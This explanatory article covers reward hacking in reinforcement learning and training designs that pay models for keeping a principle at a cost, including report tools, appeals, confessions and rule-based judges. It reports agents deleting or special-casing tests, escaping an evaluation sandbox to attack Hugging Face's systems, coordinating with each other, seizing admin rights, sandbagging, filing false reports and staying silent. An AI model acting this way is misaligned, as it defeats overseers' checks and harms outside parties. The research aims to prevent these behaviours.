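# Rewarding AI models for keeping a principle when it costs them task reward

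## Why principles and rewards come into conflict in training

Developers want large language models to follow principles, meaning general rules of conduct such as being honest or never gaming an evaluation. But they also train the models by reinforcement learning, which rewards results with a numerical score, and a model can often score higher by cheating or overstating its results than by keeping the principle. One family of AI safety proposals would build training tasks in which honesty or rule-keeping lowers the score, then reward the model for keeping the rule anyway. What a model would learn from that reward is open to dispute.

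### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution set by its weights (the numbers inside the network). The same prompt can therefore yield different answers on different tries. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by sampling several answers to a task and having a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, score each one. The training system then updates the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The task reward is the score for the result that the task checks, such as passing a set of tests.

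Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common version of the method. It gives each answer an advantage, which is the answer's score minus the average score of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a programming task, and the grader gives 1 to each solution that passes the tests and 0 to the rest. If two pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successes have an advantage of about +1.73 and the six failures about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two successes and lowers it for the six failures, in proportion to their advantages. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. If all eight answers earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the model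 learns nothing from the task.

Training assigns credit to the answer as a whole, so when a model reasons carefully for a thousand tokens and then guesses correctly, the update strengthens the guessing along with the reasoning. The credit depends entirely on what the grader checks, which is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. For example, no program can recognise good software in general, so developers write one that runs a few dozen tests. Code that passes the tests is usually good, but when it isn't, the update still reinforces it.

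Reward hacking is getting a high score by a route that the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives two examples. About a decade ago, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle round collecting the same targets and never finished the race. More recently, a training task asked an agent to recreate a software package without seeing the original, and gave it an interface for comparing outputs. The agent found a vulnerability in the interface, read the original through it and copied it into its submission. In its written reasoning, the agent raised the possibility of "a grading integrity issue" but continued: "We just need solve. Fine." The submission earned a high reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. The optimisation itself had worked correctly, because the grader rewarded matching the original and the copy matched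 it exactly.

### Tests that contradict the specification

A coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs, might be given a specification for a function that takes 10% off every order of 100 euros or more. The agent can read the tests. One correctly expects 270 euros for an order of 300, but another wrongly expects 250 for an order of 250, where the specification gives 225. The agent can implement the specification and fail the second test. Or it can special-case the tests by writing the correct function and adding a line that returns 250 whenever the order is exactly 250. That program passes every test but overcharges customers whose orders are exactly 250 euros.

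In GRPO, with eight answers and the same scoring as before, if all eight answers implement the specification, they all fail, their advantages are zero and the model doesn't change. If one answer special-cases the tests, its advantage is about +2.65, which is larger than either success received in the ordinary task because success is rarer in this group. The seven honest answers get about −0.38 each. Once seven of the eight answers special-case the tests, the one remaining honest answer gets about −2.65. An agent that stopped and explained that the tests contradict the specification would do no better, since the grader only checks whether the tests pass. A training task like this one, in which keeping a principle lowers the task reward, is a conflict environment.

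Models do take the dishonest route in tasks like this. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with conflicting test cases, where the right outcome is to report the conflict and accept failure. Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs on one task and 41% on another, altering or deleting tests that its instructions told it to leave alone. Ignorance does not explain the cheating. When the researchers strengthened or weakened an internal signal that tracks how badly a task is going, the cheating rate on the first task moved between 39% and 97%, but the model still recognised that nothing could satisfy the tests. These results cover only two tasks and one model, and the behaviour varies. In preliminary runs on a different benchmark, where honest solutions existed and a forbidden shortcut was available,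 Gemma-4-31B never used the shortcut.

Tasks without any such conflict don't separate the rule the developers intended from other rules that earn the same reward. Suppose every test suite agreed with its specification and every cheat failed. The honest answer would always score highest, and an agent that follows "implement the specification" would act exactly like one that follows "implement the specification unless the tests disagree" or "do whatever passes". The grader would give all three the same scores, so the updates would not favour the intended rule, even though the three could lead to different behaviour on new tasks.

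### How often tasks are broken

The best counts of faulty tasks come from benchmarks, the fixed task sets developers use to measure their models. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the original SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, contained tasks that were impossible to solve. OpenAI released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, but later found fundamental design flaws in that version too and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

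The estimate comes from two reviews of 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspect. In one, AI agents investigated the tasks with access to their code and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the whole set). Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so any broken tasks it missed would raise these percentages.

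OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. Some tests require implementation details that the prompt never mentions. Some prompts leave out requirements that hidden tests enforce, and others point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests, as in the discount example. These three faults can make a sound solution fail. The fourth is thin tests, which let an incomplete fix pass, and an agent gains nothing by admitting that its fix is incomplete.

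Pass rates on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, a model fails 144 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, it must be passing at least 56 of them, or at least 105 on the engineers' count. Thin tests account for some of these passes, and lucky guesses about hidden requirements probably account for others. Models can also pass by cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the public logs of past changes. A broken task creates a conflict between principle and reward only when a model has some such way to pass it, and capable agents often do.

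Faulty tests are only one source of trouble. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied agents that run into everyday errors such as missing files, unreachable web pages and misconfigured machines. The agents kept looking for other ways to finish, some of which were unsafe or harmful.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a cybersecurity benchmark of 898 tasks built from real software vulnerabilities. Each task gives an agent an input that triggers a flaw, and the agent must turn it into a working attack that retrieves a secret string, the flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant each agent to work alone and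 without internet access. The agents found a way to use an internal server for software packages as a message board, used flaws in the same server to reach the internet, and compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure between 11 and 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry by the evaluation organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack.

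Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without attacking anything. But some had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the solver used the intended vulnerability, and they tried to learn how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues took this to be the main motive for the attack, whereas OpenAI put more emphasis on the search for ready-made solutions. An automated reading of 100 agents' transcripts, which the investigators had no time to check closely, found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so most agents seem to have wanted both. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so there was no second check to fool.

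Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI said that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Some of the 198 may still be solvable, but Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, more than the 198 that OpenAI's models never solved. Both figures can be right if some of the recorded successes came by other routes, which a grader that checks only the flag would not detect.

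The agents gained little by discovering that a task was impossible. Under the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit", OpenAI observed that they rarely gave up. With a grader that checked only for the flag, a correct explanation of why no flag was obtainable would have earned the same as any other failure. One agent concluded that the flaw it had to use could never lead to the flag, because the target program discarded the flaw's output. It then posted a request for ideas, which opened the message board where other agents later organised the attack. Another agent acknowledged in its reasoning that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

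Wijk and colleagues also searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to hacking and cheating, rather than to impossible tasks. They found three to six such agents, none of which alerted anyone. Some noted that they had no user to notify or no way to report externally, but none looked for one.

An evaluation doesn't change a model's weights, so the habits seen in this one must have come from elsewhere, and OpenAI traced several of them to training. On 8 May, a training task told an agent to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access, which made the task unintentionally impossible. After working on it for a long time, the agent tried to break into the package server. Another task required a post on a mock social network to carry a particular timestamp, but the interface offered no way to set one. The agent discovered that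 its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. This kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but it concedes that at its scale it cannot easily ensure that every problem has an intended solution. When a break-in is the only attempt that earns reward, training reinforces it just as it reinforces a lone special-casing answer.

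It is less certain how far training alone explains the incident. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's commercial products. The setting therefore greatly affected whether the models acted on what they had learned.

### Paying for the principle

One remedy OpenAI listed was wider use of graders that assess how an agent went about a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A separate reward like this for keeping a principle is an adherence reward. In the discount example, an agent would receive it for implementing the specification even though it then fails the faulty test, or for using a report channel, which is a permitted way to say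 that the task is flawed. The adherence reward would have to make up for the task reward the agent lost.

A model rewarded for keeping a principle at the expense of task reward could learn one of three things. It could learn the principle its developers intended and keep it in situations unlike any training task. It could learn a narrower rule, such as reporting contradictory tests but not admitting to a disappointing result of its own. Or it could learn to produce whatever the grader can recognise as adherence, in which case it would be honest only as far as the grader can check.

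## How a training task can pay a model for giving up reward

Researchers studied the trade-off between good conduct and game points before coding agents existed. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with players' actions labelled as morally good or bad, including actions that help to win. Their agents behaved better, with little loss of progress in the games, when a language model trained on moral judgements lowered the value of actions it classed as wrong. MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, used 134 choose-your-own-adventure stories to measure how much agents lied, did harm or sought power while collecting points. In both collections the labels existed before any agent played, so the researchers could score conduct by looking up the labels. The faulty test in the discount task has no label, so the agent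 has to point it out, and the training system has to check whether the agent is right before rewarding it.

### A report that pays more than a pass

Roger Dearnaley's essay *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, published by March 2026, sets out a full scheme for this. During training, the model can call an extra tool to report that a test is flawed and explain how to exploit the flaw. The report can replace an attempt at the task or perhaps accompany one. If judges accept the report, the model receives more reward than it would for a full pass. Dearnaley suggests 110% but leaves the figure to be tuned.

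Scoring an accepted report above a pass matters because GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose seven of eight answers to the discount task special-case the tests and score 1, while the eighth reports the contradiction. If the report also scored 1, every advantage would be zero and the model wouldn't change. If the report scored 1.1, its advantage would be about +2.65, and each of the seven hacks would have an advantage of about −0.38.

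Rewarding a model for reporting flaws in a task encourages false reports, so someone has to check them. Dearnaley argues that proving a flaw must be much easier for the model than doing the task, because otherwise a model that has found one may be better off keeping quiet. He asks for a description of how the hack works and how to carry it out, along with two short submissions that any judge would expect to fail. The submissions differ by only a few lines, which apply the hack and make one of them pass.

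Suppose the discount task's test suite contained only the two tests described earlier. An agent could write one submission that returns 270 for an order of 300, 250 for an order of 250, and nothing for any other order. It could then write a second that differs only in returning 225 for the order of 250. A judge would quickly see that neither is a discount function. But the first passes every test and the second fails, although the specification requires 225. This kind of proof works when the agent can see or probe the tests. It works less well for an impossible task without a loophole, such as the spreadsheet task whose files the agent couldn't access, because the agent has no passing submission to show.

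Several large language models with different prompts would judge each report, and a human would confirm their verdict soon afterwards. The judges could also question a copy of the model that wrote the report. If the demonstration failed, the training system would give the report and the task to another model trained to be a skilled reward hacker. If that model got a hack working, the judges would decide whether it had used the reported flaw or a different one. Dearnaley thinks this process would be practical because valid reports should be rare. That may be optimistic, because if training tasks are broken as often as those in SWE-bench Pro and the model attempts each task many times, the judges would keep receiving reports about the same flaws.

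Planted tasks help catch abuse. The developers firmly believe some are secure, because models trained to hack have failed to break them even after the developers made them harder. A model that reports one of these is probably reporting too freely, so it gets a large penalty or temporarily loses the reporting tool. Other planted tasks contain a flaw the developers know about. A model that reports the flaw gets the usual bonus. Passing triggers an investigation, and a model that passed by using the flaw gets a severe penalty. Dearnaley would make some planted tasks very hard, presumably because a false report or a quiet hack is most tempting when honest work is unlikely to succeed.

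If the judges reject a report, the model receives neither reward nor penalty, unless it makes a habit of mistaken reports. It then gets the same task again and is told that the report tool is no longer available. The judges read the new submission alongside the old report. A model that tries the hack it described receives a severe penalty, and if the hack works, the developers learn that the report was right. So an agent that correctly reported the discount test but wasn't believed must implement the specification and fail the test to avoid a penalty, and it receives no reward for either the report or the honest attempt.

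Each accepted report also goes to a human security expert, and the developers repair or withdraw the task and look for the same flaw elsewhere. They may have to resume training from an earlier saved copy of the model if many earlier passes turn out to have been hacks, or if the expert finds that the model persuaded the judges to accept a false report.

Dearnaley offers the scheme as a replacement for inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that it may cheat, so that cheating is less likely to teach it to misbehave in other ways. He estimates that inoculation prompting reduces this wider misconduct by something like 75–90%. He thinks reporting might work better because an honest person who found a flaw in a test would tell whoever set it. However, the training would also give the model practice at finding ways to cheat, which he notes a dishonest user might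 exploit. The scheme is untested, and he expects that outside researchers would struggle to test it without help from a leading AI company.

### Reporting after the score is known

An agent that reports before it submits can't always be sure its hack would have worked. Another design lets it check first. The developers tell the model that each training task is meant both to train it and to expose faults in the task. The model writes its answer, runs the grader and sees its score before the training system updates any weights. If the score is higher than the work deserves, the model can submit a bug report instead of the answer. A separate judge then compares the answer with what the prompt asked for. If the answer would have scored far more than it merited, the model gets more reward than the answer would have received. Otherwise, it gets a penalty.

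The developers fix the bug and return the model to the task with a note that it found the bug. They might add how many reports it has made recently and how many were valid. As the bugs run out, ordinary work should become the easier way to score.

On the discount task, the agent would add its line for orders of 250 euros, see a perfect score, and then give up that score for a higher one by reporting the line. But rewarding the whole sequence would strengthen the special-casing along with the report. The developers could instead reward only the text of the report, unless the model had set out to look for bugs. To know whether it had, they would rely partly on the model's own account.

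Human reviewers can't keep up if many parallel attempts all report the same bug, and the model in training can learn to fool a model acting as judge. One check replaces much of the judging with a measurement. The reporting model writes instructions for using the exploit, and a weaker model follows them on a random sample of tasks. The report counts as valid only if the weaker model scores much higher with the instructions than it otherwise could, and also agrees that they describe an exploit. Without the second condition, good advice on solving the tasks properly would count as a bug report, since that also raises the score.

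The special-cased discount is hard to verify this way, because a trick that fits one faulty test won't work on a random sample of other tasks. The reporting model would have to specify which tasks its exploit applies to. At the other extreme, a trick that defeats every grader could be shown on a single task that the developers have made impossible to pass honestly. The model could also submit a repair, which developers would test by having a model try the exploit again and checking that its score no longer rises. These checks suit graders that run programs. When the grader is a language model scoring an essay, it is much harder to prove that 8 out of 10 was too high.

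### Appeals with a stated probability

An appeal procedure lets the agent pause at any point to argue that the task is impossible or ambiguous, or challenge the grader's verdict before the score becomes final. The agent must attach evidence that someone else can check quickly. For example, it shows that files are missing, or asks the one question that would settle an ambiguous instruction. A judge with little computing time decides the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to judges with more, and finally to a person. If the appeal succeeds, the training system restarts the attempt or corrects its score. An agent that implements the discount specification and wins its appeal against the faulty test therefore gets the pass it deserved, so it no longer loses reward for being honest, though it gets no bonus for it either.

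To discourage frivolous appeals, the agent must also state the probability *p* that its appeal will succeed. The training system scores that forecast with the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability:

*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *o* is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. A lower score is better, so the system can subtract *B* from the reward for the appeal. An agent that states 0.9 loses 0.01 if the appeal succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. If the true chance of success is *q*, the average loss is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when the agent states the true chance. For an appeal with a 60% chance of success, the agent loses 0.24 on average if it states 0.6 and 0.33 if it states 0.9.

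But the Brier score measures the accuracy of the forecast, not the merit of the appeal. An agent can therefore make a hopeless appeal without penalty if it gives the appeal a zero probability of success. A penalty also gives agents a reason not to appeal, because they can avoid it by never appealing.

The design therefore includes checks on silence. At random points the training system starts an appeal on the agent's behalf, and the agent has to fill in the probability. If an agent that hadn't appealed puts the chance at 0.9, it apparently noticed the fault and kept quiet, so the system penalises it. The penalty has to be for the earlier silence, because penalising the stated number would teach agents to give low probabilities in forced appeals. Developers can also plant tasks they know are impossible and penalise agents that don't appeal. The random checks still have to continue, because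 agents might learn to recognise the planted tasks and appeal only on those.

A persuasive appeal could mislead the judge. To guard against this, the judge can assess the task before and after reading the appeal, and a second judge can compare the two assessments. Some disputes will still be unclear, and the system can mark these as unresolved and make no update.

### Whether models use a report channel

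No published training results cover the report tool, the exchange of a score for a bug report, or the appeal. The nearest experiment gave agents a report channel without training them or rewarding reports. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, used nine programming problems whose checkers were known to be faulty. Eight models from five companies attempted each problem five times in each of four conditions. Agents had a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority, a written policy prohibiting hard-coded answers and changes to the test files, both, or neither.

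Agents with neither measure hacked the tests in 23.6% of runs. The rate was 15.0% with the report tool, 9.7% with the policy and 5.3% with both. Six of the eight models never hacked when they had both. The other two were Gemini models, and one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked more often with either measure alone than with neither. Agents solved about half the problems with or without the measures, so they don't seem to have used reporting as a way to give up.

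Agents used the tool in 16.4% of runs when they had no policy and in 26.4% when they did. Many noticed a fault but didn't report it. Across 1,800 runs, which included a further condition with a one-line instruction against hacking, agents raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments 44.3% of the time, but mentioned one in the final answer only 11.8% of the time. Agents sometimes reported faults without being rewarded for it, which matters for training because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces on some of its tries. A model that never reported would never receive the bonus.

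The accuracy of the reports is weaker evidence. Of 154 reports, 153 named the actual fault, and agents hacked before or after reporting in only two of those 154 runs. But a false report would have gained them nothing. Gomez also gave agents the tool only on faulty problems and ran the nine sound control problems without it, so no agent could raise a false alarm about a sound task. Rewarding reports could give agents a reason to file false ones. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), whom Gomez cites, found that misaligned agents in a shared environment filed false reports to eliminate competitors.

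It is also unclear how much of the reduction came from the tool itself, because the prompts that introduced it included the advice that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests". Gomez acknowledges that a neutral description would be needed to separate the tool's effect from that of the advice.

### Confessions

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model under a different arrangement, in which admitting a violation does not reduce the task reward. The model first gives its answer, which a grader scores in the usual way. A system message then asks for a confession, in which the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have satisfied, says whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy,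 and that score applies only to the confession. A model that cheated on the task keeps its task reward and can also earn the confession reward by admitting that it cheated.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way, using relatively little computation and data, and tested it on datasets designed to provoke behaviour such as hacking, scheming and inventing facts. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it was 4.4%. That is a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unadmitted must be higher. For example, it would be 8.8% if half the answers had broken an instruction. According to OpenAI, most of the unadmitted violations came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake.

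A second experiment used a deliberately weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The tasks asked for text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number, such as "(12)", after a sentence whether or not it had that many words. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting violations in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations.

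In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the odds to explain why a model might hack a task and then admit it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Hacking is then the better way to earn the task reward. In the confession, denying the hack might again fool the judge half the time. But a model that hacked on purpose can show exactly what it did, and if the judge verifies the admission more than half the time, admitting the hack earns more reward on average. Barak, Wu and colleagues expect this to hold most strongly for flagrant cheating, because it leaves the clearest evidence.

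The argument assumes that the model can't tell which lies a judge would accept. If it can, a false claim that nothing went wrong may be as hard to check as the original answer.

In a later training run with a somewhat improved method, Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became more likely to name the instruction it had broken and less likely to say only that it was unsure whether it had. The exception was a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), in which the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The trained model admitted giving wrong answers but often didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit.

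Confession training has a practical advantage over planted tasks because the judge doesn't need advance information about whether a violation took place. Developers can therefore ask for confessions in every training task, including ordinary ones. Barak and colleagues argue that this keeps the model from learning to confess accurately only in settings that look like safety tests.

In the discount task, an agent that special-cases the tests scores 1, and an agent that implements the specification scores 0. Both also get the confession reward, the first for admitting what it did and the second for truthfully saying that one test fails, so the gap between them is still 1, as it was under the ordinary grader. An adherence reward for honest work has to close that gap. OpenAI notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. Since confessing loses the model no reward, good results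 from confession training are evidence that models can learn to tell the truth under that condition, but little evidence about whether a model would learn to accept a failed test.

The method also requires keeping the two rewards separate. If the confession reward also reinforced the main answer, the model could get more reward by cheating in ways that are easy to admit and then confessing.

### Grading against written rules

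Developers can also reward adherence without a report channel. They write down the rules, set tasks that tempt the model to break them, and give a judge the rules to score each answer against. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research described an example, anti-scheming training, in 2025. This method first trains the model on examples of reasoning that refers to the rules, which mainly concern covert actions and deception. It then uses reinforcement learning with a judge that has the same rules.

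Written rules can also go into the prompt, with no training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) wrote a list of principles against reward hacking and put it in Qwen3.5-27B's prompt for coding tasks from ImpossibleBench. The model had successfully hacked the tests in 42 of the study's initial 103 recorded attempts. They found that the rules reduced hacking, but they expect prompt instructions to become less effective over long tasks, when the agent's software compresses earlier text or other agents give contradictory instructions. Rewarding a model for following the rules is an attempt to build them into its weights, so that they don't depend on the prompt.

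A simple way to combine the two payments is to add them:

*R* = *T* + *wA*

*T* is the task reward, *A* is the judge's score for keeping the rules, from 0 to 1, and *w* is the weight developers give that score. An agent that special-cases the discount tests gets 1 + 0. An agent that follows the rules and fails gets 0 + *w*, so the second agent scores higher only if *w* is greater than 1. Developers can also leave *T* out of such tasks, and then any positive *w* is enough.

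The graders that OpenAI said it was expanding after the Hugging Face incident also reward adherence. The company says many of its recent advances in alignment training are already going into its next generation of models, but it has not reported results for these graders.

### The payoffs compared

The table shows the reward each design would give on the discount task, where a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0. The figures assume a 10% bonus for the report tool, an appeal with a stated probability of 0.9, and a confession worth up to 1. The judge with written rules rates an open failure and a true report equally.

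| Design | Hack | Honest failure, no report | Accepted report | Rejected report | Published training results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test grader | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Report tool | 1, or a severe penalty if caught | 0 | 1.1 | No update, then a second try without the tool | None |
| Bug report after the score | 1 | 0 | More than 1 | Penalty | None |
| Appeal | 1, or a penalty if a forced appeal shows that the agent knew of the fault | 0 | 1 after correction, less 0.01 | 0, less 0.81 | None |
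| Confession | 1, plus 1 for admitting it | 0, plus 1 for a true account | Task score plus 1 | Task score plus 0 | Yes, at small scale |
| Judge with written rules | 1 | *w* | *w* | 0 | Yes, in anti-scheming training |

The column for honest failure shows that under the report tool, the bug report and the appeal, an agent that implements the specification, fails the faulty test and says nothing gets no more reward than under the ordinary grader. It may not have noticed the fault, or it may have been unable to prove it. These three schemes reward finding a fault and convincing a judge of it, which takes skill as well as honesty. Among the designs that reward honesty more than hacking, only the judge with written rules rewards an agent simply for accepting the failed test.

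## The view that it teaches the intended principle

The hopeful view of conflict environments is that they teach a model the principle its developers intended. The case for it begins with a kind of mistake that ordinary training can't correct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Training could not separate the two rules because both earned the same reward, but levels with the coin on the left would have separated them.

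As the first section explained, sound coding tasks also fail to distinguish honesty from behavior that only resembles it. The faulty discount test reveals the difference, as a level with the coin on the left does, because a model that is honest only when honesty doesn't reduce its reward will special-case the test.

### Eliminating the rule that holds only when it is free

Suppose an observer has watched a model behave well throughout ordinary training and considers three rules that fit everything the training has rewarded. The model may be keeping the principle, keeping it only when doing so loses no task reward, or doing whatever the grader rewards. The observer gives these rules illustrative weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

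Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each weight by the probability that the reading would have produced the observed behaviour, then rescales the results to add up to 1. On ordinary tasks all three readings always lead to good behaviour, so the weights stay the same. Suppose the model then implements the specification on the faulty discount test, in a design where honesty receives more total reward than special-casing. A model that keeps the principle only when doing so loses no task reward would have special-cased the test. A model that does whatever the grader rewards most would have been honest. The observer therefore multiplies the weights by 1, 0 and 1, and divides the results by 0.7, their sum.

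| Reading | Starting weight | After ordinary tasks | After keeping the rule at a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the principle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Keep it only when it is free | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Do whatever the grader pays for | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.29 |

The result holds even if a model following the middle reading would still be honest 5% of the time. The reading's weight would then fall from 0.3 to 0.02 after one honest episode and to about 0.001 after two. A few conflict environments can therefore nearly rule out the middle reading, which no number of ordinary tasks can do.

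These episodes do not, however, separate the two readings that survive. The principle started with 2.5 times the weight of "do whatever the grader pays for", and that ratio is the same at the end. Further episodes of the same kind would not change it. Episodes in which the two readings lead to different actions would not help either, because the grader would then reward the action that goes against the principle. An essay by Redwood Research on what it calls the behavioral selection model makes the general point that training favours whatever motives cause the behaviour that gets selected. Two motives that cause the same behaviour are equally favoured. Anyone who expects the principle to win therefore needs another reason to think it starts ahead of the other reading or gains on it during training.

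### Where reinforcement learning departs from Bayes' rule

The calculation describes how an observer should revise an opinion. Reinforcement learning changes a network, and nothing guarantees that the network changes in step with the observer's weights. The two procedures do coincide in one case. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, studied training that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The best possible model under this objective gives each output *x* the probability

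*π\**(*x*) = *π*₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *π*₀ is the original model's probability, *r* is the reward and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the starting opinion and the reward as the evidence. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, rewrites the objective as *β* log *Z* minus *β* times the divergence between the trained model and *π\**. The first term is fixed, so the objective is highest when the trained model equals *π\**.

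The formula confirms part of the argument by elimination, because the exponential multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded outputs by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. But it also shows that an output with lower reward may be only partly eliminated, depending on *β*. Suppose a model special-cases the discount test seven times for every honest report, and a report earns a reward of 1.1 against 1 for the hack. With *β* at 0.05, the odds of a report rise by a factor of about 7.4, and reports go from 12.5% of the two kinds of answer to about 51%. With *β* at 0.2, reports reach only 19%.

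Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. This comes closer to outright elimination but also destroys the variety of the model's writing. Real training lies somewhere in between. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance.

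The analogy also fails in a more basic way, because Korbak and colleagues' formula assigns probabilities to outputs, while the observer assigns weights to rules. A network does not store a list of weighted rules. It can follow different rules in different settings, or acquire one the observer never listed, such as a rule to be honest when it lowers reward, but only in programming tasks. Bayes' rule can also raise the weight of a rule the model has never acted on, whereas reinforcement learning only strengthens what the model produces. Random sampling can disturb even the fixed ratio. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, simulated training runs that started alike ended with very different mixtures of actions, because actions sampled early gained a lead that later updates extended. Larger batches and smaller updates reduced the effect.

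This last failure doesn't rule out the hopeful view. If equal rewards preserve the mixture of motives a model starts with, or amplify whichever motive it happens to sample first, developers can try to influence that mixture.

### Which motives the reward strengthens

Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), including Dearnaley, who proposed the report tool, build their argument on that opening in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*. They distinguish between two things a model tries out during reinforcement learning, its actions and its motives for them. They use "motives" to mean high-level features inside the network, rather than feelings. These features lie between the prompt and the choice of words, stay partly the same from one task to the next, and describe the writer more than the situation.

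Reward constrains a model's actions much more than its motives. A model that is nice and one that only pretends to be nice can act identically throughout training and earn identical rewards. In a simulated business negotiation, collaboration, flattery and subtle coercion might all close the same deal on similar terms. Riché and colleagues see this freedom of motive as a danger, but also as an opportunity, because developers can steer the motives without taking away any reward. Changing only the reasons for high-scoring behaviour creates less pressure to get around the training method, for example by pretending to be aligned, than preventing the behaviour does.

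An update strengthens a whole answer, including its reasoning, so training strengthens a motive that is more common among high-scoring answers than among all attempts. Suppose a model attempts the discount task 100 times. In 30 attempts it reasons about charging customers correctly, and in 70 about getting the tests to pass. Perhaps three of the 30 find a justification for special-casing the test, and 50 of the 70 special-case it too. If the ordinary grader rewards only these 53 answers, reasoning about customers appears in about 6% of the rewarded answers, compared with 30% of all attempts, so training weakens it.

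If using a report tool earns more reward than a pass, attempts that reason about customers can report the fault and be rewarded for it. If 20 of those 30 attempts use the tool and only 10 of the other 70 do, then two-thirds of the highest-reward answers contain reasoning about customers, and training strengthens that reasoning. The figures are invented, but in general a permitted honest route helps if well-motivated attempts take it more readily than the others. That seems likely at the start of training, when a model that thinks about the customers has an obvious reason to report the fault and a model intent on passing has to discover that reporting earns more reward. The advantage may shrink later, once the second kind of model has learned this.

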